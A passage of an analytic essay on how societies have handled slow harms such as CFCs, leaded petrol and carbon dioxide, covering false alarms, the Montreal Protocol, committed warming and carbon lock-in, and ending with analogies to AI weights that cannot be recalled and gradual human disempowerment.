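The 88 cases are not a fair sample of all warnings. Most came from a few books, largely by critics of regulation, so the list favours famous American disputes and would miss a needless rule that nobody fought over. The test is also lopsided, because harmlessness is much harder to establish than harm. Of the 32 cases with a settled verdict on the original risk, four (12.5%) were false alarms. If all 32 undecided cases also turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 36 of 64 (56%).

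Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also argued that the original journal version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values. That would make its count of false alarms too low. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

Their definition also leaves out alarms that governments rightly ignored, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but it means the study can't show how often warnings are wrong. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to measuring that. He took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's collection and judged 18 warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings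 and False Alarms*. Warnings were more likely to be right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, as Rowland and Molina's did. Mazur's cases were all controversial enough to make the news, so his figure may not hold for warnings that got less attention.

With odds like these, a credible warning justifies research and cheap precautions, but not always a ban. Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms cost relatively little, which is fair for saccharin but harder to defend for nuclear power. Critics argue that exaggerated fear of reactors left the United States more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner don't consider this fear a false alarm, because accidents and waste are real risks and utilities were already cancelling reactors over their cost. But Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million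 deaths from air pollution. Even if fear explains only part of the slowdown in nuclear power, it probably prolonged the harm from fossil fuels.

### Did the harms grow unnoticed?

Of the three harms, ozone depletion best fits the description "unnoticed". No one is known to have suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer before 1974, about 14 years after they came into wide use and more than 40 years after their invention.

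For about a century, scientists knew that carbon dioxide causes warming but did not see it as a danger. Governments have had warnings from their own advisers since 1965, and most fossil carbon dioxide emissions have come since then.

The harms of leaded petrol and asbestos did not go unnoticed. Officials heard the warnings at the start and allowed sales to continue, although the full extent of the damage went unmeasured for decades. The harms of DDT and PCBs were partly noticed. Scientists knew early that both could poison animals, but they discovered thinning eggshells and the spread of PCBs through the sea only in the 1960s.

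Manufacturers noticed the harms of PFAS during the roughly four decades when the public did not. The 42-year detection lag for PFAS therefore reflects both how long companies took to share what they knew and how long scientists took to find it out.

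## Do the phase-outs show that civilization corrects its mistakes?

Governments have ended nearly all production of CFCs for uses that release them into the air, and no country still sells leaded petrol for ordinary cars. Both phase-outs show that people can correct a slow harm worldwide. They are weaker evidence that people usually correct such harms, because a few companies made each product, the substitutes were cheap, and a country gained by giving the product up even if no other country gave it up.

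### From spray cans to a worldwide ban

After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) points out that giving up aerosols was a small sacrifice and that skin cancer was easy to picture. European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign exchange from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. American resolve also weakened. In 1982 members of the US delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known then what they knew now.

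The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 changed the politics. The next year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed a worldwide limit on them. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear, but CFCs were not especially profitable, the company had made progress on substitutes, and a worldwide limit would stop foreign rivals from undercutting it. The Reagan administration's budget office still resisted strong controls. Then White House economists calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost.

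In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Even with those cuts, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production entirely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty was easy to strengthen because its members can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a vote that binds all of them, without ratifying a new agreement. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years.

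### How lead left petrol

Countries removed lead from petrol one at a time, without a treaty. In the United States, the EPA required large filling stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974 and then lowered the average lead content in steps. The Reagan administration considered loosening the limits in the early 1980s, but in 1985 the EPA instead ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986. Refiners could trade lead allowances with one another, so those that could cut lead cheaply did so first.

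The EPA's economists estimated that the 1985 rule would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and save drivers about $900 million in maintenance, because lead salts corrode spark plugs and exhausts. By those estimates, the rule would have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless to health. They valued the benefits to children's health at another $600 million and the benefits of lower blood pressure in adults at $5.9 billion, though the evidence on blood pressure was newer and less certain.

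The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union, China and India largely ended its use around 2000. More than 100 countries still sold it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme, governments, and oil and car companies formed a partnership to help those countries stop. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped selling it by 2006, and Algeria, the last country to do so, stopped in July 2021. The last large maker of the lead additive, the British company Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying its products.

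Leaded petrol was last sold 99 years after the first credible warning about it. Even counted only from 1975, when American carmakers began to fit catalytic converters, the phase-out took 46 years. That is twice the 23 years between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and the worldwide end of CFC production in 2010.

### When acting alone pays

International environmental problems often resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Sunstein argues that CFCs were not such a case for the United States, citing official estimates of how each choice would have affected Americans. He contrasts these with economists' estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States refused to ratify.

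| Action | Benefit to the US ($ billion) | Cost to the US ($ billion) | Net ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC cuts by the US alone | 1,363 | 21 | +1,342 |
| CFC cuts by all parties | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Kyoto cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| Kyoto cuts by all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |

The estimated benefits of cutting CFCs depend on predicted cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and on a fairly low discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. But if the true benefits were a tenth as large, the United States would still have gained, by acting alone, more than six times what it spent. Consistent with this, Sunstein also notes that many countries cut CFCs before the treaty took effect and by more than it required. The treaty may deserve less credit for the early cuts than for the later ones, especially in poorer countries.

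The Kyoto figures are more fragile. They come from an economic model that estimated modest damage from warming, and Sunstein does not vouch for them, since he is explaining what officials believed at the time. The underlying problem is that a country bears the full cost of its cuts but gets only part of the benefit. It gains by acting alone when

*s* × *D* > *c*,

where *D* is the worldwide damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, *s* is the share of that damage that falls on the country, and *c* is the cost of avoiding the tonne. The EPA put *D* at about $190 in 2023. If a tenth of the damage fell on the United States, only cuts costing less than $19 a tonne would pay. In 2024 the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated damage about six times larger than earlier work had found, large enough for the United States to gain from deep cuts on its own. Their result is disputed,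 but it shows that whether climate change is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how bad the damage is.

Burning fuel also harms people nearby. Most of the deaths from smoke and exhaust occur in or near the country that burns the fuel, which gives its government a reason to act alone. But a government can reduce this harm without cutting carbon dioxide emissions, because filters can remove most of the particles from a power station's smoke and leave the carbon dioxide.

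The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a response to Sunstein's work, argues that aggregate costs and benefits are a limited guide to what will happen politically. Britain's position on CFCs supports this argument. Ozone depletion would have given British people more skin cancer too, but for years one company's losses carried more weight. In both phase-outs, the companies that stood to lose were either small relative to the economy or able to sell the replacement.

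### Few producers, trade limits and payments

A small group of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so regulators could control production at a few factories instead of policing hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Even fewer companies made lead additives. Substitutes were also available. Spray cans could use hydrocarbons, electronics makers found they could clean many circuit boards with water-based products, and refiners could raise the quality of petrol by processing it further.

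The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Its members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty or import products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a country could not profit by becoming a haven for CFC factories. Poorer countries got money as well as extra time. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990, richer countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has now ratified the treaty, and the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers it, says they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

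The payments are becoming less generous. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The previous three-year package was just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The United States had argued that it was too high, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA). The large unspent balance gives that view some support, but the new total is at most 57% of the panel's estimate.

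### What the phase-outs left unfinished

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the air was declining only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, although countries had reported almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and a model of the winds to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency had already found Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11 because it was cheap. After a government crackdown, emissions from the region fell back to their earlier level by 2019.

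The violation lasted about six years before anyone reported it, but emissions fell within about a year of the discovery. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase, since few monitoring stations are close enough to other industrial regions to detect their emissions. The ground network that tracks the ozone layer is now shrinking, according to the WMO's latest bulletin, as described in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November 2026 meeting, governments discussed adding stations for the controlled gases in poorly covered regions, but could not agree on how to run them or on measures against illegal trade.

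Another gap is that the treaty doesn't limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, meaning raw material that they convert into something else. When governments allowed this, experts estimated that well-run plants leaked about 0.5% of what they made, and expected feedstock use to fall once CFC production ended. *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) reports that the leak estimate was based partly on industry figures and seemed plausible because a company that leaks feedstock loses money.

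Both expectations were wrong. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They estimated typical losses at 3.6%, with 2.5 percentage points from production, 0.5 from distribution and 0.6 from conversion into the final product. The first sign of trouble came from carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that was once the main raw material for CFCs. Its emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after the 2010 ban, far more than a 0.5% leak and other known sources could explain.

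Reimann and colleagues then projected the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions under different leak rates.

| Feedstock leaks from 2024 | Year chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 level |
|---|---|
| None | 2065 |
| 0.5% | 2066 |
| 3.6% (4.3% for carbon tetrachloride) | 2073 |

The seven-year delay has a range of six to eleven years and depends on forecasts of demand for plastics and refrigerants. It is a setback to recovery but would not lead to a collapse. Ozone should recover sooner than these dates in most places, because rising carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The 2022 scientific assessment projected recovery by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive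 summary of the 2026 edition is finished, and NOAA's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of December as the release date for the full report.

Governments have known about the leaks for several years, but a working group on feedstocks could not reach agreement at the treaty's November 2025 meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture that traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, presents a similar problem. Measurements in the air imply higher emissions than countries report, and in 2026 governments only encouraged one another to share data voluntarily.

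The 2026 ozone hole was large mostly because of the weather, not because the treaty failed. It covered 25 million square kilometres on average at its height, the seventh-largest area in 48 years of records and the largest in about a decade. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that keeps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. According to the WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, and its maximum ozone loss was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. Because the hole can change this much from one year to the next, its size in a single year is poor evidence about recovery.

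Leaded fuel is also still used in small aircraft with piston engines. In 2017 these aircraft released about 470 tons of lead in the United States, around 70% of the country's airborne lead emissions, but less than 0.2% of the lead that American petrol contained each year in the early 1970s. In 2024 Congress required airports that already sold the fuel to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they offer an approved unleaded replacement. The delay protects pilots whose engines need high-octane fuel, but it prolongs lead exposure for families who live beside the runways.

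### Replacements that caused new harm

Regrettable substitution means replacing a harmful product with one that causes a different harm. CFCs were an example, since they replaced poisonous refrigerants. The table lists one widely used refrigerant from each later generation. Ozone damage is measured relative to that of the same weight of CFC-11, and warming over a century relative to that of the same weight of carbon dioxide.

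| Refrigerant | Type | Ozone damage | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Original CFC | 1 | 10,200 |
| HCFC-22 | Interim substitute with some chlorine | 0.055 | 1,760 |
| HFC-134a | Substitute without chlorine | 0 | 1,300 |
| HFO-1234yf | Short-lived substitute | 0 | Less than 1 |

Each replacement was less harmful, kilogram for kilogram, than the one before. HFCs became a problem because people used so much of them. In 2016, consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year, mostly because HFCs were replacing the older chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without controls, yearly emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The amendment, adopted in 2016, requires richer countries to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and most developing countries to cut them by 80% by 2045. Of the treaty's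 198 parties, 175 have ratified it, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

The 2022 ozone assessment estimated that the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). In the simulation without the Montreal Protocol, CFCs alone caused 1.7 °C of warming by late in the century. Switching to HFCs was therefore much better than keeping CFCs, and governments agreed to limit HFCs while their use was still growing. This seems to be a correction, though an imperfect one.

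The newest refrigerants, HFOs, have drawbacks too. Factories make many of them from carbon tetrachloride, and Reimann and colleagues identify growing demand for it as a main cause of the leaks that delay ozone recovery. HFO-1234yf also breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, a highly persistent compound that some regulators count among the PFAS. The replacement of lead also caused pollution. Some American refiners used MTBE to maintain octane, but it leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater, and several states later banned it.

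### The case against self-correction

The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol are a small and favourable sample of how the world handles slow harms. Of seven such substances (carbon dioxide, CFCs, leaded petrol, DDT, asbestos, PCBs and PFAS), only these two have nearly disappeared from their main uses everywhere. DDT is a third if we exclude malaria control, which the Stockholm Convention allows. Builders still use more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year, and millions of tonnes of PCB-containing material still have to be destroyed. Carbon dioxide does the most harm of the seven, and its emissions are still growing and heading for a record in 2026.

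That share is probably too low for harms in general, because a list of famous slow harms leaves out those that regulators stopped early. It also leaves out some large successes, such as the fall of more than 90% in American sulphur dioxide emissions since 1980, which greatly reduced acid rain. But the harms that were easy to stop are the least relevant to a global catastrophe.

Governments can also undo corrections. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026, and the next month the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. The agency has also moved to drop several PFAS limits and proposed in 2025 to relax some deadlines for replacing HFCs. Earlier reversals did not last. American officials regretted the aerosol ban in 1982 and considered weakening the lead limits at about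 the same time, yet by 1987 the United States had led the world on both issues. The current reversals are broader, and climate policy has no single rule that a later government could restore quickly.

Governments have also made some progress on climate change. A draft decision from the November 2026 climate summit presents the fall in projected warming since 2015 as a sign that the Paris Agreement is working, but it accepts that warming will peak above 1.5 °C, the limit governments had agreed to pursue. This progress is still far from ending the harm, because warming continues until net carbon dioxide emissions reach about zero.

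### Conditions that can be tested elsewhere

The histories of CFCs and leaded petrol suggest six conditions, which somebody could check for another technology before knowing how its story ends:

1. A few companies make nearly all of the product.
2. A substitute exists that does the same job at little extra cost.
3. A large country gains more than it spends even if it acts alone.
4. Independent scientists can measure the pollutant and trace it to its source.
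5. At least one powerful industry benefits from the change.
6. Countries that stay out lose trade, and poorer countries that join receive money.

| Condition | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cheap substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some uses |
| Gain from acting alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Independent measurement | Yes | Yes, from the late 1960s | Partly | Yes |
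| Industry that benefits | Chemical makers | Carmakers | None of similar power | Solar, battery and electric car makers |
| Trade limits and payments | Yes | No | No | Few |

Leaded petrol was phased out without trade limits and with only modest help for poorer countries, so the sixth condition may not be necessary. That condition may explain why phasing out CFCs took half as long, though two cases can't establish that.

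Asbestos is a better test of the list because it was not one of the cases the list was drawn from. It meets the first three conditions, since a handful of countries mine nearly all of it, builders have substitutes, and a country that bans it protects mainly its own workers. It should therefore have been easy to end, but it is still in use, so those conditions are evidently not sufficient. No industry comparable to the carmakers pushed for the change, and there is no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. A small group of countries has also repeatedly blocked attempts to add chrysotile, the main type used today, to the Rotterdam Convention, which requires exporters of listed substances to get the importing country's informed consent.

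Carbon dioxide does worst on the number of producers and users. Coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so a few companies could not replace them by agreement, and many of the largest producers are state-owned companies whose governments depend on the income. The substitutes have improved greatly as solar power and batteries have become cheap.

Earlier policy helped create some of the conditions. Sunstein argues that once the United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans, American companies had a reason to look for alternatives and less to lose from a worldwide limit. The EPA's decision to require unleaded fuel made catalytic converters practical, and every car fitted with one added to demand for unleaded fuel. German subsidies in the 2000s helped create the market in which solar panels became cheap. In each case a government acted before all the conditions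 were in place, which made it easier for others to act later.

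## Which of these harms can be undone, and what does that suggest about AI?

Some harms fade after people stop using the product that caused them, but others continue for decades.

| Substance | What recovers once use stops | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | The ozone layer, over several decades | Skin cancers that extra ultraviolet light has already caused |
| Leaded petrol | Lead in blood, mostly within months | IQ points that children have already lost |
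| DDT | Birds of prey, within a few decades | DDT left in soils and sediments, for decades |
| PCBs | Levels in many animals, at first | Millions of tonnes of contaminated material, until somebody destroys it |
| Asbestos | Little, for people already exposed | Diseases that appear 20 to 50 years after exposure |
| PFAS | PFOA and PFOS in blood, over several years | Contaminated soil and groundwater |
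| Carbon dioxide | The temperature roughly stops rising | Most of the warming so far, for centuries |

Committed warming is the further warming that past emissions alone would still cause. It differs from carbon lock-in, in which equipment, institutions and habits built around fossil fuels keep emissions going, because it depends on physics rather than on people. Many people confuse the two and assume that warming works like asbestos disease, with decades of further harm already on the way.

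### Warming in the pipeline

For years the best-known estimates of committed warming assumed that the composition of the air would stay fixed. The ocean takes up most of the heat that greenhouse gases trap, which slows warming at the surface. Even if their concentrations stopped rising, the surface would keep warming until the ocean caught up. Wigley (2005), in *The climate change commitment*, calculated that this delayed warming could exceed 1 °C. For models that held the air at its composition in 2000, IPCC (2007) reported average warming of about 0.6 °C by the 2090s compared with 1980–1999, with a likely range of 0.3 to 0.9 °C.

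But the composition of the air stays fixed only if people keep emitting. The ocean and land absorb about half of current carbon dioxide emissions, so holding the concentration steady would at first take emissions of roughly 20 billion tonnes a year. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* that this "committed" warming comes mainly from those future emissions. They say the prominence of the fixed-composition estimate in the 2007 report led to a widespread misunderstanding. Matthews and Solomon (2013) objected in *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* that people had taken the estimate to mean that temperatures would keep rising however fast emissions fell.

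### What happens when emissions stop

The zero-emissions commitment is the change in global temperature after people stop adding carbon dioxide to the air, counting any they remove. Two processes pull it in opposite directions. The deep ocean gradually warms and draws less heat from the surface, which raises the surface temperature. Meanwhile the ocean and the land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, so the air traps less heat. MacDougall and colleagues express the balance as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

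λ × ZEC = ε × ΔN − F(ocean) − F(land).

ZEC is the temperature change in degrees since emissions stopped, and ΔN is the fall in the planet's heat uptake over the same period. The ocean takes up nearly all of this heat. The two F terms are the reductions in trapped heat from the carbon that the ocean and the land have absorbed since emissions stopped. The efficacy ε measures how strongly ocean heat uptake cools the surface, and λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming.

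Suppose, with invented figures, that the climate feedback parameter λ is 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, the efficacy of ocean heat uptake ε is 1.3, and heat uptake falls by 0.6 watts per square metre. The fall in uptake then has a warming effect of 0.78 watts per square metre. If carbon dioxide falls from 550 to 474 parts per million, the air traps about 0.80 watts per square metre less heat. The two effects nearly cancel, and the planet cools by less than 0.02 °C. But if ε is 1.6, the planet warms by 0.13 °C. Researchers don't know ε precisely, which is one reason their models disagree.

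MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models in which people emit 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, about a third more than the total from 1850 to 2024, and then abruptly stop. Fifty years later the temperature had fallen by 0.07 °C on average, with results ranging from 0.36 °C of cooling to 0.29 °C of warming. Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, fitted a simpler model to ten newer simulations and found the same balance, with about 0.2 °C of warming from the ocean and 0.2 °C of cooling from falling carbon dioxide. They call the similar speed of the two processes a physical coincidence.

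The spread between the models matters because, at about 0.1 °C per 180 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, an extra 0.29 °C is equivalent to some 520 billion tonnes, or twelve years of current emissions. The result also depends heavily on how much carbon the land absorbs after emissions stop, which MacDougall and colleagues call concerning. Many of the models leave out carbon from thawing permafrost or the shortage of nutrients that can limit plant growth.

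The zero emissions commitment is also less reassuring at higher emissions. Among models run with emissions of 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, the average further warming was 0.10 °C and the highest was 0.52 °C. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports early results in which temperatures stay nearly flat if emissions stop at or below about 2 °C of warming, but most models keep warming if emissions stop later. Current policies point to more than 2 °C of warming.

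These experiments all cover only carbon dioxide. If people stopped every emission at once, sulphate particles would wash out of the air within weeks and expose the warming they now mask. Methane levels would then fall over a few decades, cooling the planet. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026) summarises a study by Nathaniel Tarshish and colleagues, who estimate that reaching the Paris Agreement's net-zero target this century and staying there would lower the global temperature by at least 0.6 °C over the following centuries.

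### What continues anyway

Even if the temperature holds steady or falls, the sea keeps rising, because the deep ocean expands as it warms and ice sheets take centuries to adjust. The ocean also keeps acidifying as it absorbs carbon dioxide. *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions* (Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues) simulates worlds in which all greenhouse gas emissions stop in a given year and estimates how far the sea would rise above its 1995–2014 level by 2300.

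| Emissions stop in | Rise by 2300 on a path like current policies (metres) | Rise by 2300 with very strict cuts (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2050 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2090 | 1.08 | 0.44 |

These are central estimates from simplified models, and ice sheets are the least certain part. If emissions follow the current-policy path until 2090, the likely range is 0.69 to 1.77 metres.

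Matthews and Solomon distinguish "irreversible" from "unavoidable". Earlier studies had found that the warming people have already caused will last at least a thousand years unless people remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. That makes it irreversible for practical purposes, but it does not make further warming unavoidable. The same distinction applies to the sea-level estimates. Cutting emissions can no longer prevent the first 0.29 metres of rise, but the 0.64 metres that separate the two paths by 2090 depend on future emissions.

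Sea-level rise therefore resembles asbestos disease much more than warming does. Almost all future warming will come from future emissions, so the inertia of power stations, firms and governments matters more than the inertia of the climate.

### Why emissions don't simply stop

Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" in a 2000 paper. A widely adopted technology gets cheaper and better as its makers gain experience, and other businesses grow up around it, attracting more users. The petrol car brought filling stations, mechanics, road-building agencies and suburbs, and the people who ran them had reasons to lobby for rules and public money that favoured cars. Unruh called such a combination a techno-institutional complex and argued that it can keep out a cleaner technology even when switching would make economic sense.

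In 2016 Karen Seto, Unruh and four colleagues distinguished between lock-in caused by infrastructure, institutions and behaviour. Infrastructure creates lock-in because its owners have already paid for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that power from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, including $30 for construction, and that solar power costs $50. Nobody would build the coal plant, but an owner who already has one will keep running it, because fuel and upkeep cost only $40.

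Institutional lock-in comes from laws, subsidies and agencies that favour fossil fuels. Seto and her colleagues stress that it is often deliberate, since powerful groups work to create rules that protect their position. Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and expectations, such as living far from work because everyone drives. The types reinforce one another, and researchers have no agreed way to measure them together, according to *Synergistic impacts of low-carbon city pilot policy and information consumption pilot policy*. Some compare a region's emissions with the carbon it absorbs, while others combine several indicators into an index.

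Infrastructure is the easiest of the three to measure. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much carbon dioxide all the equipment burning fossil fuels in 2018 would emit if people used it as heavily, and for as long, as in the past. They assumed lifetimes of 40 years for power stations and 15 for cars. The total was 658 billion tonnes, and proposed power stations would add 188 billion. The IPCC's 2022 assessment gave nearly the same figures. At 0.1 °C per 180 billion tonnes, the existing equipment alone would cause almost 0.4 °C of further warming, whereas the average result in the models is a slight cooling once carbon dioxide emissions stop.

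The estimate of 658 billion tonnes depends on how long owners choose to run their plants and how heavily they use them. If owners close plants after 20 years and run them at 20% of capacity, the total falls to around 200 billion tonnes. If they keep them for 60 years at 80%, it rises to nearly 1,500 billion. Changing the lifetime of power stations and factories by five years changes the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* replaces the flat 40-year lifetime with a forecast for each coal unit. Retirement age matters because much of the equipment is young. China's coal plants were 11 years old on average in 2018, compared with about 40 in the United States, and China accounted for 41% of the committed emissions.

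Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) estimates that people could emit another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide while keeping warming to 1.5 °C, the Paris Agreement's lower limit. That is about a quarter of Tong and colleagues' total for existing equipment, though some of that total has been emitted since 2018.

Closing plants early may cost less than one might expect from the size of their committed emissions. Power stations and factories accounted for more than three-quarters of the committed emissions but less than a quarter of the equipment's estimated $22 trillion value. That is more than 10 kilograms of future carbon dioxide per dollar of plant. At the EPA's estimate of $190 of damage per tonne, each dollar of plant would cause at least $1.90 of damage, though closing a plant also means paying for a replacement.

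Lock-in has weakened in some places. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget*, 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while growing, compared with 22 in the previous decade. Those 40 produce about a quarter of the world's fossil emissions.

### What people cannot recall about AI

The closest AI counterpart to carbon dioxide already in the air is anything its makers cannot take back, most clearly a model's weights once they are public. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In early 2023 Meta shared a model called LLaMA with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted its weights online. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. A company that publishes weights deliberately also cannot withdraw the model, whatever anyone later discovers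 about it.

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the existing models would not change, but people would keep finding new uses for them, for example by connecting them to better tools or training them further for a narrow purpose. Meanwhile, defenders would fix some of the weaknesses the models could exploit. The danger could rise or fall after publication stopped, as the temperature can after emissions stop. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, and there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel out.

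Lost skills are a less exact counterpart because people can relearn them, though this can take years. British shipyards went so long without designing a new class of nuclear submarine that many experienced designers had left by the time work began on the Astute class. The government brought in engineers from the United States, which still had the skills, and the first boat entered service about five years late. If every country had stopped designing nuclear submarines at once, the delay would presumably have been much longer.

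Skills can also disappear one generation at a time, the way lead harmed children. A doctor who never learned to diagnose patients without software may not learn later, but a medical school can still teach the next class if it has teachers who know how.

### Dependence on AI as lock-in

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose their influence over society as AI replaces their work. They describe four pressures that would lead firms to adopt AI and make it hard for them to reverse course, and each has some parallel in the history of fossil fuels.

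The first pressure is competition. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI systems decide faster and more cheaply, so managers may hand over authority even if they would all prefer not to. British mill owners faced similar pressure to adopt steam power once their rivals had it.

AI also scales more easily than people do. An expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. This resembles Unruh's increasing returns but may be stronger, because each extra copy costs so little.

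Kulveit and colleagues also point to gaps in governance. Employers must pay minimum wages, social security contributions and payroll taxes for human workers, but few equivalents for AI systems. Tax and labour laws can therefore favour replacing people even if nobody intended it, but companies that benefit would have reason to defend them.

The last pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, doesn't require capable AI. If students and employers expect AI to take over a job, they stop investing in the skills for it, and the resulting shortage makes AI more necessary. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within about five years. Medical schools and hospitals kept training them, and radiologists remained in demand. If everyone had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would have been short of radiologists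 and would have had to rely on software whether or not it was good enough.

Long contracts can have the same effect as a paid-for coal plant. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. A buyer that must pay for computing even if it goes unused has a strong incentive to find more uses for it. The chips wear out or become outdated within several years, but a gas-fired power station built to run them could last 40 years, which would add to carbon lock-in in the ordinary sense.

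Reorganised firms are harder to judge, because some have already changed course. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cutting costs, and it began recruiting people again. Klarna could rehire easily because plenty of people still had the skills. That would be harder after every large company had made the same choice for a decade.

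Institutions that no longer need human labour are the most serious case. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people get their spending money from work, and that governments depend on taxes from that work. They infer that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that profited from AI could also use some of their earnings to shape policy and public opinion, much as Unruh's complexes do.

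Oil states are the nearest historical test of the claim about taxes. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing oil revenue did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests a government can keep representing people whose taxes it doesn't need, at least if its institutions were strong beforehand. But oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and police, while a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

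### Where the comparison fails

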